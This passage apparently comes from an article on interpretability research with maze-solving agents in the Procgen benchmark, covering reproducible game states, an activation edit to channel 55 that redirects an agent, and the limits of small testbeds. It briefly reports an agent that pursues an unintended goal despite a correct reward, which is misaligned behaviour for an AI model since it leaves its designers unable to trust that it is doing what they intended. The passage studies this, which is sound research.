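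The software gives researchers unusually close control. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, each game's own code is often under 300 lines, so researchers can add loops or change the starting square without too much work. They can also save the exact state of a game and reload it to run an edited and an unedited network from the same moment. The maintainers have also left some known bugs unfixed so that published results stay reproducible.

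Some conclusions don't depend on scale. One capable agent with the wrong goal, however small its network, is enough to show that a correct reward and varied training levels don't guarantee the intended goal. The edit to channel 55 shows that changing a single activation can sometimes redirect a trained agent. We can't estimate from either result how often the same thing happens in other systems.

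Some methods could fail on a small network in a coarse maze and still work on a larger network trained in a richer world. This could happen if, as Hilton and colleagues suggested, features become interpretable only when training is varied enough. A small network has fewer parts to examine, but they aren't necessarily easier to interpret. This weakens the argument for small testbeds that a method which fails on a small network has little chance on a large one.
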